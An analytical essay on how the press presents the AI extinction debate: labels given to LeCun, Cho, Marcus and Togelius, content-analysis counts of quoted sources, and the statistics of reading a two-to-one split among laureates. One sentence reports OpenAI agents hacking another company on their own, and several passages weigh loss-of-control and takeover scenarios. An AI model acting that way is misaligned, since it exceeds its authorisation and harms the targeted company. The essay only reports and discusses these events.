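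LeCun still worries, as he did in 2023, that alarm will leave a few companies in control. De Agostini (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that this "regulatory capture" concerns him more than extinction does. To explain why people inside AI companies are afraid, he told Forlini that the effective altruists among them suffer from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give AI risk a high priority.) Even if he is right about their state of mind, it is not evidence about what the machines will do.

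### "NYU professor" or "Meta's chief AI scientist"

LeCun joined NYU in 2003, was the founding director of its Center for Data Science, and joined Meta in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* page. For about twelve years, a reporter could truthfully have identified him with either NYU or Meta.

The BBC gave both of LeCun's titles on 30 May 2023, with the NYU professorship first. International Business Times, whose account follows the BBC's closely, kept the professorship and dropped Meta. Its readers saw the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warning about their own technology and a university professor who thought the warnings overblown, but were not told that he was a senior scientist at a competitor. In The New York Times on the same day, Roose identified LeCun only as the leader of Meta's AI research, so his readers could easily have assumed that LeCun didn't sign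 because of company policy.

Taylor and Mogg, covering an event that Meta had organized, both named the company first. TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* did the same. In it, LeCun likened existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult".

| Story | LeCun's label |
|---|---|
| TRT World (Associated Press), May 2023 | Works at Meta |
| The New York Times, 30 May 2023 | Leads Meta's AI research |
| BBC, 30 May 2023 | NYU professor, who also works at Meta |
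| International Business Times, 2023 | NYU professor |
| Mogg, June 2023 | Meta's chief AI scientist |
| Taylor, June 2023 | Meta's chief AI scientist, then NYU professor |
| TIME, while he was at Meta | Meta's chief AI scientist, then NYU professor |
| TechSpot, 2024 | Meta senior researcher, then NYU professor |
| Brown University, April 2026 | NYU professor, then executive chairman of AMI Labs |
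| 박, October 2026 | Chairman of AMI Labs, formerly of Meta |

Six of the ten put Meta first or mention only Meta. Only three put NYU first, and one of those reports on a lecture given on a university campus.

Calling LeCun an "NYU professor" suggests a scholar with nothing to sell, while calling him "Meta's chief AI scientist" suggests a man defending his employer, which gave its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so. The conflict of interest was real, but it probably doesn't explain his opinion, because he kept that opinion after leaving Meta. According to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he still holds his NYU chair. He also now has a company of his own to promote. The BBC needed about five extra words to give both jobs, and other reporters could have done the same.

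### Cho: "just one individual"

Cho did foundational work on neural machine translation, which helped lead to the transformer. Bengio supervised him, and he says he has studied under or worked with all three laureates. VentureBeat interviewed him soon after the extinction statement and introduced him as a prominent researcher who thought that "doomer" narratives distract from the real issues.

Cho read the full transcript of the recent Senate hearings on AI, and it made him sad. Senator Lindsey Graham had raised the military use of AI, which was already happening, and Sam Altman of OpenAI could not offer any proposals for regulating it. Nobody discussed how AI might make health care better and more equitable. Cho said that existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room".

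He listed rogue AI beside nuclear weapons and climate change as things that can "of course" be dangerous, and he thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter claiming that rogue AI could not possibly happen. He saw the disagreement as a normal one between people who assign different probabilities to future events and weigh the outcomes differently. Because both steps involve judgment, he thought Hinton and Bengio were entitled to theirs.

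Cho objected to how the press and the organizers of open letters used Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Letter-writers always put "Geoff and Yoshua" at the top, he said, and the media had revived the story of the hero scientist who works alone in his laboratory for twenty years and comes out with a finished discovery. Thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had built machine learning. Cho used to think the hero story was harmless fun, but he changed his mind when he saw people combine it with predictions of doom.

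VentureBeat then asked Cho what he would tell fellow researchers about AI risk. He said he didn't usually tell people, because he was just one individual and his authority was "not well-calibrated". Forecasters call a person calibrated when the events she rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A weather forecaster can check this within a few months. Nobody can check it for human extinction, so neither a Turing Award nor an NYU professorship shows whose estimate is better. An editor who presents Cho as the opposing voice to Bengio has to disregard this answer.

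Cho did not entirely follow his own rule. He agreed with Sara Hooker, of the research lab Cohere for AI, that the people raising the alarm were loud but still a fringe group, even within machine learning. That is a claim about how many researchers hold a view, and Cho gave no count to support it, just as LeCun gave none for his silent majority.

### Marcus: not extinction, but poor control

In June 2023 the news agency AFP interviewed Marcus in San Francisco, and newspapers around the world published the story. The Star in Malaysia ran it under the headline *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. The sentence below the headline attributes a weaker claim to him, that the threats "may currently be" overblown.

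In the interview, which the Taipei Times (2023) printed at length, Marcus said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried that people were building AI systems they could not control very well, which he thought posed many risks, though perhaps not literally existential ones. He described a scenario in which someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war. Asked in effect whether this amounted to extinction, he said he didn't know. In the short term he was most afraid for democracy, because he expected the people best at spreading disinformation to start winning elections.

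Marcus had signed the pause letter in March, but he did not sign the extinction statement in May. The two decisions were consistent, since he thought companies were releasing powerful systems too fast but doubted that such systems would kill everyone. He asked why the signers who were building AI themselves were working on it at all. Sitting beside Altman at a Senate hearing in May, he had argued for a national or international agency to govern AI. A reader who saw only the "overblown" headline would not guess that he had asked for both a moratorium and a regulator.

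Three years later, Marcus was more combative. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responded to the television interview that Jacob Coxon gave after resigning from Anthropic. Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and thought him well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he did not think that working there qualified anyone to predict how a war between people and machines would go, and he complained that the media rarely distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge.

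Marcus granted that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but he did not believe that machines were trying to take over now or would be soon. He also wrote that nobody on the alarmed side had explained in any sophisticated way how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. His skepticism is narrower than LeCun's because it allows that a machine could do enormous damage short of extinction.

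He also claimed that a decade of doom talk has mostly enriched the companies the doomers fear, with investors putting in billions more after each warning. Investors also respond to sales and new products, so it is hard to say how much of the money came because of the warnings. He was probably right that the warnings did not scare investors away.

The label for Marcus has stayed much the same. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, published during the September 2026 debate, recommended him as a respected "critic/skeptic of AI". "Critic" suits him better, because a reader could easily take "skeptic" to mean that he isn't worried.

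### Togelius: intelligence is a weasel word

Togelius, a professor at NYU's engineering school, comes closest to the plain denial that headlines attributed to several of the others. In a November 2023 blog post, *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, he wrote that "there is no credible existential threat from AI". He attributed the fear to overactive imaginations, encouraged by companies that would gain if regulation removed their competitors.

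Togelius had set out his reasons in April, in a post about the video game Elden Ring. The game is a huge piece of software that nobody fully understands. It can read and write files on a player's hard drive and communicate over the internet, and it is full of violence and the collapse of civilizations. Nobody thinks it will kill us all, and Togelius asked why anyone should laugh at that idea about a game but take it seriously about "some distant relative of GPT-4".

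He thought the argument went wrong at the obvious reply, that Elden Ring isn't intelligent. In his account, the doomer observes that a system has one property, notes that a different property would be dangerous, and calls both "intelligence." Without that word, he argued, people would have to say which systems can improve themselves, deceive people or want anything, and explain how those abilities would lead to taking over the world. He pointed out that the most powerful people on earth are not the ones with the highest IQ scores. He conceded that someone could make a logically coherent argument by assuming a superintelligent being with the right properties, but compared this to proving the existence of God by definition.

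Togelius was right to ask for particulars. In April 2023 he said he knew of no AI system that had goals, could modify itself and could spread over the internet, except in ways that were also true of the video game Elden Ring. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company on their own, which is one of the concrete abilities he asked to see. Hacking a company is still a long way from causing extinction, and Marcus says nobody has explained how AI would get from one to the other.

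In his November post, Togelius argued against regulating large AI models. He reasoned that inspectors can keep track of nuclear weapons because making them takes rare uranium, costly centrifuges and thousands of workers, while AI needs only arithmetic that any computer can do. If governments restricted one method, researchers would switch to another, so he concluded that effective regulation would have to cover everyone's personal computers, a prospect he found horrible. He wanted to ban attempts to regulate large models but allow rules for particular products such as credit scoring. His argument is weaker for the most capable models, because companies train them in very large data centers that are easy to find. Togelius thought future methods might not need such centers. He may turn out to be right, but a government could regulate the data centers in the meantime.

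The popular technology site BGR had covered the Elden Ring post in *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*. The summary was mostly fair, but it ended by saying that Togelius sees no reason to fear AI. His post, however, lists impersonation, hidden bias and "widespread machine bullshitting" as problems that society will have to deal with. More recently, according to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, he warned that people may hand over so much of their thinking to AI that little room is left for human excellence.

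### The objection that fits neither side

Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, told ABC News in July 2023 that much of the extinction talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". The passage AI Now reprinted calls the institute a nonprofit and does not mention NYU, so its readers would not have counted her as an NYU voice. She added that current systems work somewhat like applied statistics and have no deeper understanding, no empathy and certainly no sentience. This is capability skepticism again, and it might calm someone who thinks ChatGPT is alive. It does less for someone worried about a capable machine that doesn't care about people, since a lack of empathy is part of that fear.

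The better-known objection is that warnings about AI's future dangers distract people from the harm it does now. Emily Bender raised it against the extinction statement, and Margaret Mitchell raised it against Hinton in May 2023. Mitchell also told the Associated Press, in the story carried by TRT World, that Hinton had not used his years of influence at Google to speak out, particularly about the company's 2020 ouster of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before they were widely sold. Google later forced out Mitchell too.

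The fullest version of the objection came from Montreal. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They reasoned that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. It could do without them only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and each step toward such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

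They also objected to the extinction statement's call for a "global priority". Governments can pass only so many laws a year, they argued, so concentrating on superintelligence would take attention from surveillance, manipulation, biased decisions and lost jobs. They wanted research on extinction to continue and objected only to ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They likened the case for that ranking to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however improbable it is. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny, which Hinton and Bengio deny.

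One argument in the essay has held up badly. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers would not want their field shut down or run like nuclear weapons research, and took this as a sign that, at some level, those researchers think extinction is remote. But Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, still works at Anthropic. Marcus thinks Hubinger is wrong but accepts that he is sincere, and wrote that many people at these companies have found justifications for carrying on. So where people work is poor evidence of what they believe about the danger.

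The BBC printed a reply to this objection from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who said that people shouldn't treat present and future risks as rivals, since fixing some of today's problems can help with tomorrow's. Richards and colleagues thought that work on today's harms would also reduce the distant risk, but that a focus on the distant risk could crowd out work on today's harms. Researchers have since run experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

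This objection also applies to the optimists. In October 2026, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that boosters and doomers have more in common than it seems, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. It cites Emily Bender's complaint that the press believes industry insiders of either kind and puts outside critics in a "sceptics box". The press groups Mitchell and Bender with LeCun and Togelius, though Mitchell and Bender blame the companies for harms that LeCun and Togelius rarely dwell on. A story that pairs Hinton with LeCun leaves out people who think both are discussing the wrong problem.

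### Was NYU really the skeptical side?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the press quoted NYU people as doubters or as worriers, so the impression rests on a handful of cases, which are weaker evidence than they seem.

In the eleven stories compared earlier, LeCun is the only person from NYU presented as a doubter. The other academics in that role came from Princeton and Oxford. Cho gave a long interview to a trade publication and asked people not to rely on his authority. Marcus had retired from NYU and supported a pause. BGR didn't mention Togelius's university, and ABC's quotation came from an institute that readers would not have connected with NYU. The strongest evidence of a pattern is that the BBC put LeCun's professorship before his job at Meta, and that AFP described Marcus to readers in several countries as an NYU emeritus professor.

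NYU's publicity may have strengthened the impression. NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) promoted an interview in which LeCun told the New York Times that the industry was heading toward a dead end. The engineering school promoted Togelius's opinion that artificial general intelligence is a "convenient fiction". Both items are about capabilities, and neither professor was speaking for the university.

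Other people at NYU take the danger seriously. Samuel Bowman, a professor who works on language models, founded the university's alignment research group and later went on leave to do safety research at Anthropic. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, published a paper in 2010 that treated an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and discussed how people might contain the resulting machines. Togelius has written several posts arguing that an intelligence explosion is not believable. The two NYU professors therefore hold opposite views on this central scenario, and a reporter could have quoted either.

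Three of the four people who wrote the Noema essay work at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. If a few skeptical professors put NYU on one side of the argument, Mila would belong there too, and few people would describe Bengio's institute that way. Some NYU researchers took a more useful approach to the disagreement by helping to lead a 2022 survey that asked hundreds of language researchers, among many other things, whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

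## Counts of who gets quoted in AI news

Eleven hand-picked stories can show how reporters build a laureate pairing, but not how often they do it. Researchers measure that kind of frequency with content analysis, in which they collect articles by a fixed rule, record the same features of each one, and count how often each feature appears. Several teams have done this for AI news, though they counted different things in different years.

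### Ten names out of 150

The most detailed count of scientists in the news ends in 2019, well before the extinction warnings. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, researchers at Oxford used Google Scholar profiles to list the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They then searched coverage from September 1980 to 14 September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name together with words about AI.

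The ten most-mentioned British academics received 76.9% of their group's mentions, and the ten most-mentioned Americans received 70% of theirs. On average, an American in the top ten had about 33 times as many mentions as one of the other 140, and in the UK the ratio was about 47 to 1. The press never mentioned 56% of the Americans and 61.7% of the British, though these people had received more than half of the citations.

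Among the 150 leading researchers on the list, the team found no significant relation between academic citations and press mentions. The ten most cited academics received 7.5% of the mentions in the UK and 3.6% in the US. Everyone on the list was already near the top of the field, so this doesn't mean that reporters ignore academic standing. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that the "ten most cited" scholars take up 70% of the media space, which is true only if "cited" means cited by journalists.

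Academics with jobs in industry got more press. They made up 49 of the 300 academics (16%) and received 18.3% of the citations, but 64.8% of the mentions. After controlling for citations, field, gender and length of career, the team estimated that an industry job went with about 21 times as many mentions in the US and 35 times as many in the UK, though it warned that these estimates were very uncertain. The press could also have come before the job, since companies may hire academics who are already famous.

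LeCun, who had a chair at NYU and a job at Facebook, was the kind of academic the press favored. Hinton and Bengio taught in Canada, so a list of British and American academics should leave them out. The count therefore can't show that the three laureates dominated the news in 2019, but it does show that reporters were relying on very few scientists before there was demand for famous ones to warn of extinction or dismiss the warning.

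### Bengio before the warnings

For *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023), Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge's team analyzed Canadian newspaper coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had written it. Bengio's name appears nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, appear more often. The team also judged that newspapers relied too heavily on Hinton, the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné.

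In those years the press quoted Bengio and Hinton as advocates. The most often mentioned critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists were nearly absent. Dandurand and colleagues call computer scientists "spokespeople for this network", meaning the government agencies, universities and companies building a Canadian AI industry with more than $1 billion of public money. The scientists lent the project their reputations, and nobody held them to account if their predictions failed.

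The article came out in April 2023, a few weeks after Bengio signed the pause letter, and its writers disliked his new message too. Like Bender and Mitchell, they thought alarm about the distant future hid present harms. They also thought scientists were still using the press to shape public expectations of AI.

They are right that the press treated Bengio as an authority on the future in both periods, but their account of vested interests fits the second period badly. They wrote that Bengio, Hinton and Pineau had an interest in AI's success because they had invested their careers in it. Within weeks, two of the three were saying that AI might destroy humanity. A reader who trusted Bengio because the newspapers had always quoted him would have gone from optimism in 2019 to fear in 2023.

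The study's name count doesn't separate quotations from passing mentions, and the article doesn't give the total number of stories, so readers can't calculate Bengio's share from it. Canadian newspapers also had a local reason to write about Bengio, a Montreal scientist who had won the highest prize in his field.

### Why reporters go back to the same people

The Reuters Institute team interviewed British technology journalists to learn why so few academics get so much of the attention. Finding a new source takes time, and the source may not say anything usable, so a reporter on deadline calls someone who has already given quick, clear quotes. One journalist described finding someone with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, and then sticking with them for too long.

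Some reporters also admitted to taking quotations from other articles or from press releases. A tabloid reporter described this as close to stealing, except that he rewrote the story in his own way. Once a scientist has appeared in one article, she is easier to include in the next, whether or not she has said anything new. LeCun's phrase "preposterously ridiculous" may have spread partly this way.

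Companies also make reporters' work easier by sending them press material, and few university press offices can match that effort. One journalist estimated that he received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of those interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did it regularly. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them toward topics that had drawn readers before.

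Canadian reporters gave a reason more to do with expertise. One asked Dandurand's team who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it. This makes sense if the question is how a system works, but less sense if the question is how dangerous it is or what the maker's colleagues think.

These interviews suggest why the same three laureates kept appearing after 2023 without anyone planning it. Their prize was easy to explain, they spoke well, and LeCun posted so often that reporters could quote him without calling him. A small group of journalists also writes much of the news. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 3,098 articles published by four outlets over eleven years, more than 200 of them written by one reporter, Cade Metz. If one such reporter prefers certain sources, many readers will see those sources quoted.

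### Company voices

The laureates are only a small part of the group of people who appear in AI news. A 2018 Reuters Institute factsheet, summarized in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

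Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined whom elite American newspapers quote on AI and how that choice relates to the tone of the story. They studied 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three trained coders recorded 40 features of each article and agreed closely with one another.

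About 155 of the articles cited a person from a company, 134 cited a researcher or other expert outside one, and eight cited an activist. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Benefits outweighed costs in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, and in 12% of those that quoted only people without one, or nobody.

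Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake when they described systems they were building themselves, since a professor can be as invested in a technology as an executive. This test is better than job title because LeCun would count as having a stake when he described his own research, whichever of his employers a reporter named. It would miss other stakes, such as Hinton's in his reputation.

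Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. In that sample, 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry, while 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organizations. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles or people behind these percentages, so readers can't tell how precise they are. The sample also includes business and legal news, such as a report on a lawsuit by X, and reporters covering a company can hardly avoid quoting it.

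Barakat also looked at how the paper presented people. It called insiders "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It usually presented people from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. The skeptic in her account doubts what companies promise, but the skeptic in a laureate pairing is LeCun, whose job at Meta would have put him among her 67%. Hinton, no longer at Google, would have counted among the rest. A reader used to skeptics being independent of the industry could therefore mistake LeCun for the independent voice and Hinton for the insider.

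The counts of people from companies don't show which side of the extinction argument the press favored, because "industry" includes both executives who signed the extinction statement and executives who didn't.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Before ChatGPT, very little AI news discussed a threat to humanity. Vicsek and colleagues found it mentioned in only a few of their 208 articles. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and when it did, someone was often criticizing it. The most common complaint about AI, made in over half of the articles, was that it didn't work well enough.

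Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The articles were published in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the six months after it. Software labeled about 49,000 sentences by the kind of situation each one describes, such as a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. The researchers then compared how often each kind occurred before and after the release. Coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more central to it, and writers connected AI with danger more often.

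The researchers looked only at sentences that mention AI, left out paywalled newspapers such as The New York Times, and did not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so the shift toward danger had begun before most of the laureate pairings appeared.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, offer the best figure for extinction itself. They gathered English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported harm from AI and categorize the harms. Of 16,312 such articles, 7.24% reported an existential risk, a category that includes human extinction, loss of control over AI leading to war, and systems that act against human interests. Half of the articles reported societal risks, such as lost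 jobs and political manipulation, and a third reported legal ones, such as privacy violations and discrimination. One article could fall into several categories.

The 7.24% is a share of the articles about harm. The roughly 1,180 stories on existential risk make up less than 3% of the team's 42,853 articles on AI. Existential risk's share of the harm articles was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. It was 9.1% in outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing and 6.8% in left-wing outlets. The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and its region was 23.1%, but the published percentages would fit a sample as small as thirteen articles, three of them about existential risk.

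GPT-4o was not very accurate. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 harms by hand, and the model's overall score against their judgments was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Some of its errors were defensible readings, but it put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The team kept only the categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the cases the researchers had marked. They also lost about three quarters of their articles to paywalls and missing pages. The true share could plausibly be 5% or 10%, but 40% would be surprising.

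*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares six countries using 12,385 articles from the same period about harm. The table covers four of the risks and gives the share of each country's articles that reported each one.

| Country | Economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
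| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Extinction has no column because the researchers used a list of risks that puts it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six. It also covers chatbots that make mistakes, so the share of American articles that mention extinction must be well below 20%. The sorting was much more reliable this time, with a score of 0.90 on a test of 300 harms. But the two studies drew on the same news database for the same months, so they don't confirm each other independently.

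Within this category, the subject varied with the outlet's politics. Left-wing American outlets wrote about systems that were too weak, such as a chatbot whose safeguards people can easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote about systems that might become too strong, even to the point of annihilating humankind. Readers of the left-wing outlets would probably find Marcus familiar, and readers of the right-wing outlets would probably find Hinton familiar.

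### Too much doom, or too little

Two critics of the press looked at the coverage of 2023 and made opposite complaints.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The Techlash*, a book about the press and the technology industry, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that doomsday scenarios flooded the news. Her examples include a June 2023 TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". She also criticizes reporters for rarely mentioning who pays for the warnings. Effective altruists and the rationalists, an overlapping movement that grew up around online forums devoted to clear reasoning, have supported hundreds of organizations concerned with AI's threat to humanity. She names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as their biggest funders.

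On 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, CNN made the opposite complaint in its media newsletter, Reliable Sources. Its writer thought news organizations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and noted that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. He compared this with early 2020, when newsrooms reported on a spreading virus without conveying how serious it was.

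Over the whole period from 2022 to 2024, the counts fit CNN's complaint better. Extinction was a small part of the news about AI's harms and a tiny part of the news about AI. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press cared more about present, tangible risks, and found little evidence that it had given in to doomsday rhetoric. Weiss-Blatt also quotes one of the three researchers, Nicholas Diakopoulos, on the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI to support her argument.

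Weiss-Blatt could still be right about a few months. An average over almost three years would hide a surge in May and June 2023, and Ryazanov and colleagues did find that coverage was turning toward danger just before then. She cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other 87% could include many stories about cheating students, copyright and stock prices.

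Her best evidence is a Guardian journalist's report that an article on worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on best cases. Content analysis weights every article equally, however many people read it, so it could understate how much coverage of existential risk readers see. Suppose, only for illustration, that each story on existential risk drew five times as many readers as any other story about AI harm. Then 7% of the articles would account for about 28% of the reading.

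Nobody has counted how many stories name the funders of AI safety groups, so that part of Weiss-Blatt's complaint remains untested. She wants reporters to say who is warning about AI, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for the work. It would be fair to ask the same of any source, including people who doubt the risks. Barakat's and Vicsek's figures suggest that far more of the people in AI news are backed by company money than by effective altruist money, though companies like Anthropic make the two hard to separate.

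CNN's complaint that one headline among many was too little rests on the assumption that most researchers thought extinction a serious possibility. Counting articles can't test that assumption. The newsletter refers to "the world's most leading experts" and quotes nobody who disagreed. If almost no researchers shared the concern, one headline may have been too much.

### The count nobody has made

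None of these researchers measured how often a story sets Hinton or Bengio against LeCun, though that would not be especially hard to do. Their samples end in October 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the resignations and runaway agents of 2026.

A count of who gets quoted would start with every article about AI and extinction, or AI and loss of control, in a fixed list of outlets from January 2023 on. The list should include paywalled newspapers, which Ryazanov's and Allaham's teams mostly had to leave out, and the wire agencies. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates from the 15,539 articles they first collected. The count should include an agency story once to show what reporters do, but every time a newspaper prints it to show what readers see.

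Human coders would then list each person in the story and record whether the reporter quoted or only mentioned them, whether the quotation was new or taken from another source, and which employer the reporter named. They would also record what each person doubted or feared, separating doubts about AI's abilities from doubts about its dangers. A sample of about 860 stories would be enough to estimate a share near 10% to within two percentage points, and Allaham's team found more than 860 articles on existential risk.

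Some stories will include both sides by chance, so the share that do can't by itself establish that reporters habitually pair them. If Hinton or Bengio appears in 30% of stories and LeCun in 10%, about 3% would be expected to include both sides even if reporters never paired them deliberately. A much larger overlap would be evidence of a habit, if the stories compared are of similar length, since long articles quote more people. The same records would show whether NYU professors appear more often as doubters than as worriers.

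The most useful number would be the monthly ratio of worried to doubting researchers quoted, which could be compared with surveys of the field. If the ratio stayed close to one to one whatever the news, reporters would probably be balancing by rule. If it swung with events, as the few stories from 2023 and 2026 suggest, readers were mainly learning who had spoken up that week.

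## What three laureates or a list of signatures can show

Counting quotations can show how often readers encountered Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, but not how much they learned about other researchers. Even if the three had been chosen at random, readers would have learned very little about the others.

### Two against one

Suppose that a share p of AI researchers is worried about catastrophic risk, and that someone picks three researchers at random. The chance that two particular people are worried and the third is not is p × p × (1 − p). Any of the three could be the one who isn't worried, so the chance that exactly two are worried is 3p²(1 − p).

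| Share of researchers who are worried | Chance that three drawn at random split two to one for concern |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 24% |

A two-to-one split is most likely when two thirds of researchers are worried. But it is only about one and a half times as likely in a field where 70% are worried as in one where 40% are, so it barely helps a reader tell a large majority from a minority. For two people out of three, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share who are worried runs from about 9% to 99%. Thirty researchers drawn at random would help much more, because a twenty-to-ten split would be about seventy times as likely in the first field as in the second.

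If only 2% of researchers were worried, a random sample of three would include exactly two worried researchers about once in 850 tries. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had been chosen at random, their split would therefore be good evidence against the claim that worried researchers are a tiny fringe, but they were not.

Nobody chose the three laureates to represent the views of AI researchers. The ACM picked them in 2019 for their technical work, and reporters picked them in 2023 because they disagreed. If LeCun had signed the extinction statement, reporters who wanted a doubter would have called Andrew Ng or Gary Marcus, and their stories would have shown much the same division. Because reporters choose people who disagree, the group they quote will be divided whatever the field thinks.

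The three laureates' views also changed too quickly to be a good gauge of expert opinion. None of them mentioned extinction when they talked about the future in 2019, but by the end of May 2023 two of them were warning of it. If they reflected the field, most AI researchers would have had to change their minds in the same few months.

### Choosing between rival experts

Many readers care more about who is right than about how the field divides. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject she can't judge herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

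Jon Kåre Time, a Norwegian reporter, argues in the Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism's growing problem with expertise* that journalists are in the layperson's position too. The philosopher Alfred Moore told him that reporters overstep when they try to pick the winner of an expert dispute, but can't be neutral either, because they decide whom to call and how to describe the two sides.

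Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that only experts can check from those that laypeople can check too. Few newspaper readers can judge whether a neural network might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. LeCun's "you just don't build it" is easier to judge because it is about how companies behave. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Laypeople can see without any mathematics that such pressure undercuts LeCun's premise, and the signers are well placed to know whether it exists.

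Goldman also thinks a layperson can learn something by watching a debate. If one expert can rebut every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more, although quick and smooth replies may only show practice at debating. The laureates have given readers little debate to watch, since they mostly argue in separate interviews and short posts. Bengio did well on this test in late 2023, when he addressed LeCun's actual claims in an interview. LeCun's latest claims need the same treatment. According to 박, he said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about machines taking over AI research.

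Readers who see two laureates paired are most likely to use the test of agreement, because two experts outnumber one. Goldman warns that the number of experts who agree matters only to the extent that they reach their views separately. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence to his own opinion. More exactly, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong.

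How much the laureates' opinions should move a reader depends on whether they formed them independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each laureate would call the danger real 70% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't, and that a reader starts at 50%. After hearing Hinton, she should be 70% sure that the danger is real. If Bengio agrees after working through the question separately, she should go up to about 84%, and LeCun's dissent should bring her back to 70%. If Bengio merely copied Hinton, his agreement adds nothing, and LeCun's dissent should bring her back to 50%. With equally reliable experts, then, a two-to-one split provides at most as much evidence as one expert's opinion, and it may provide none.

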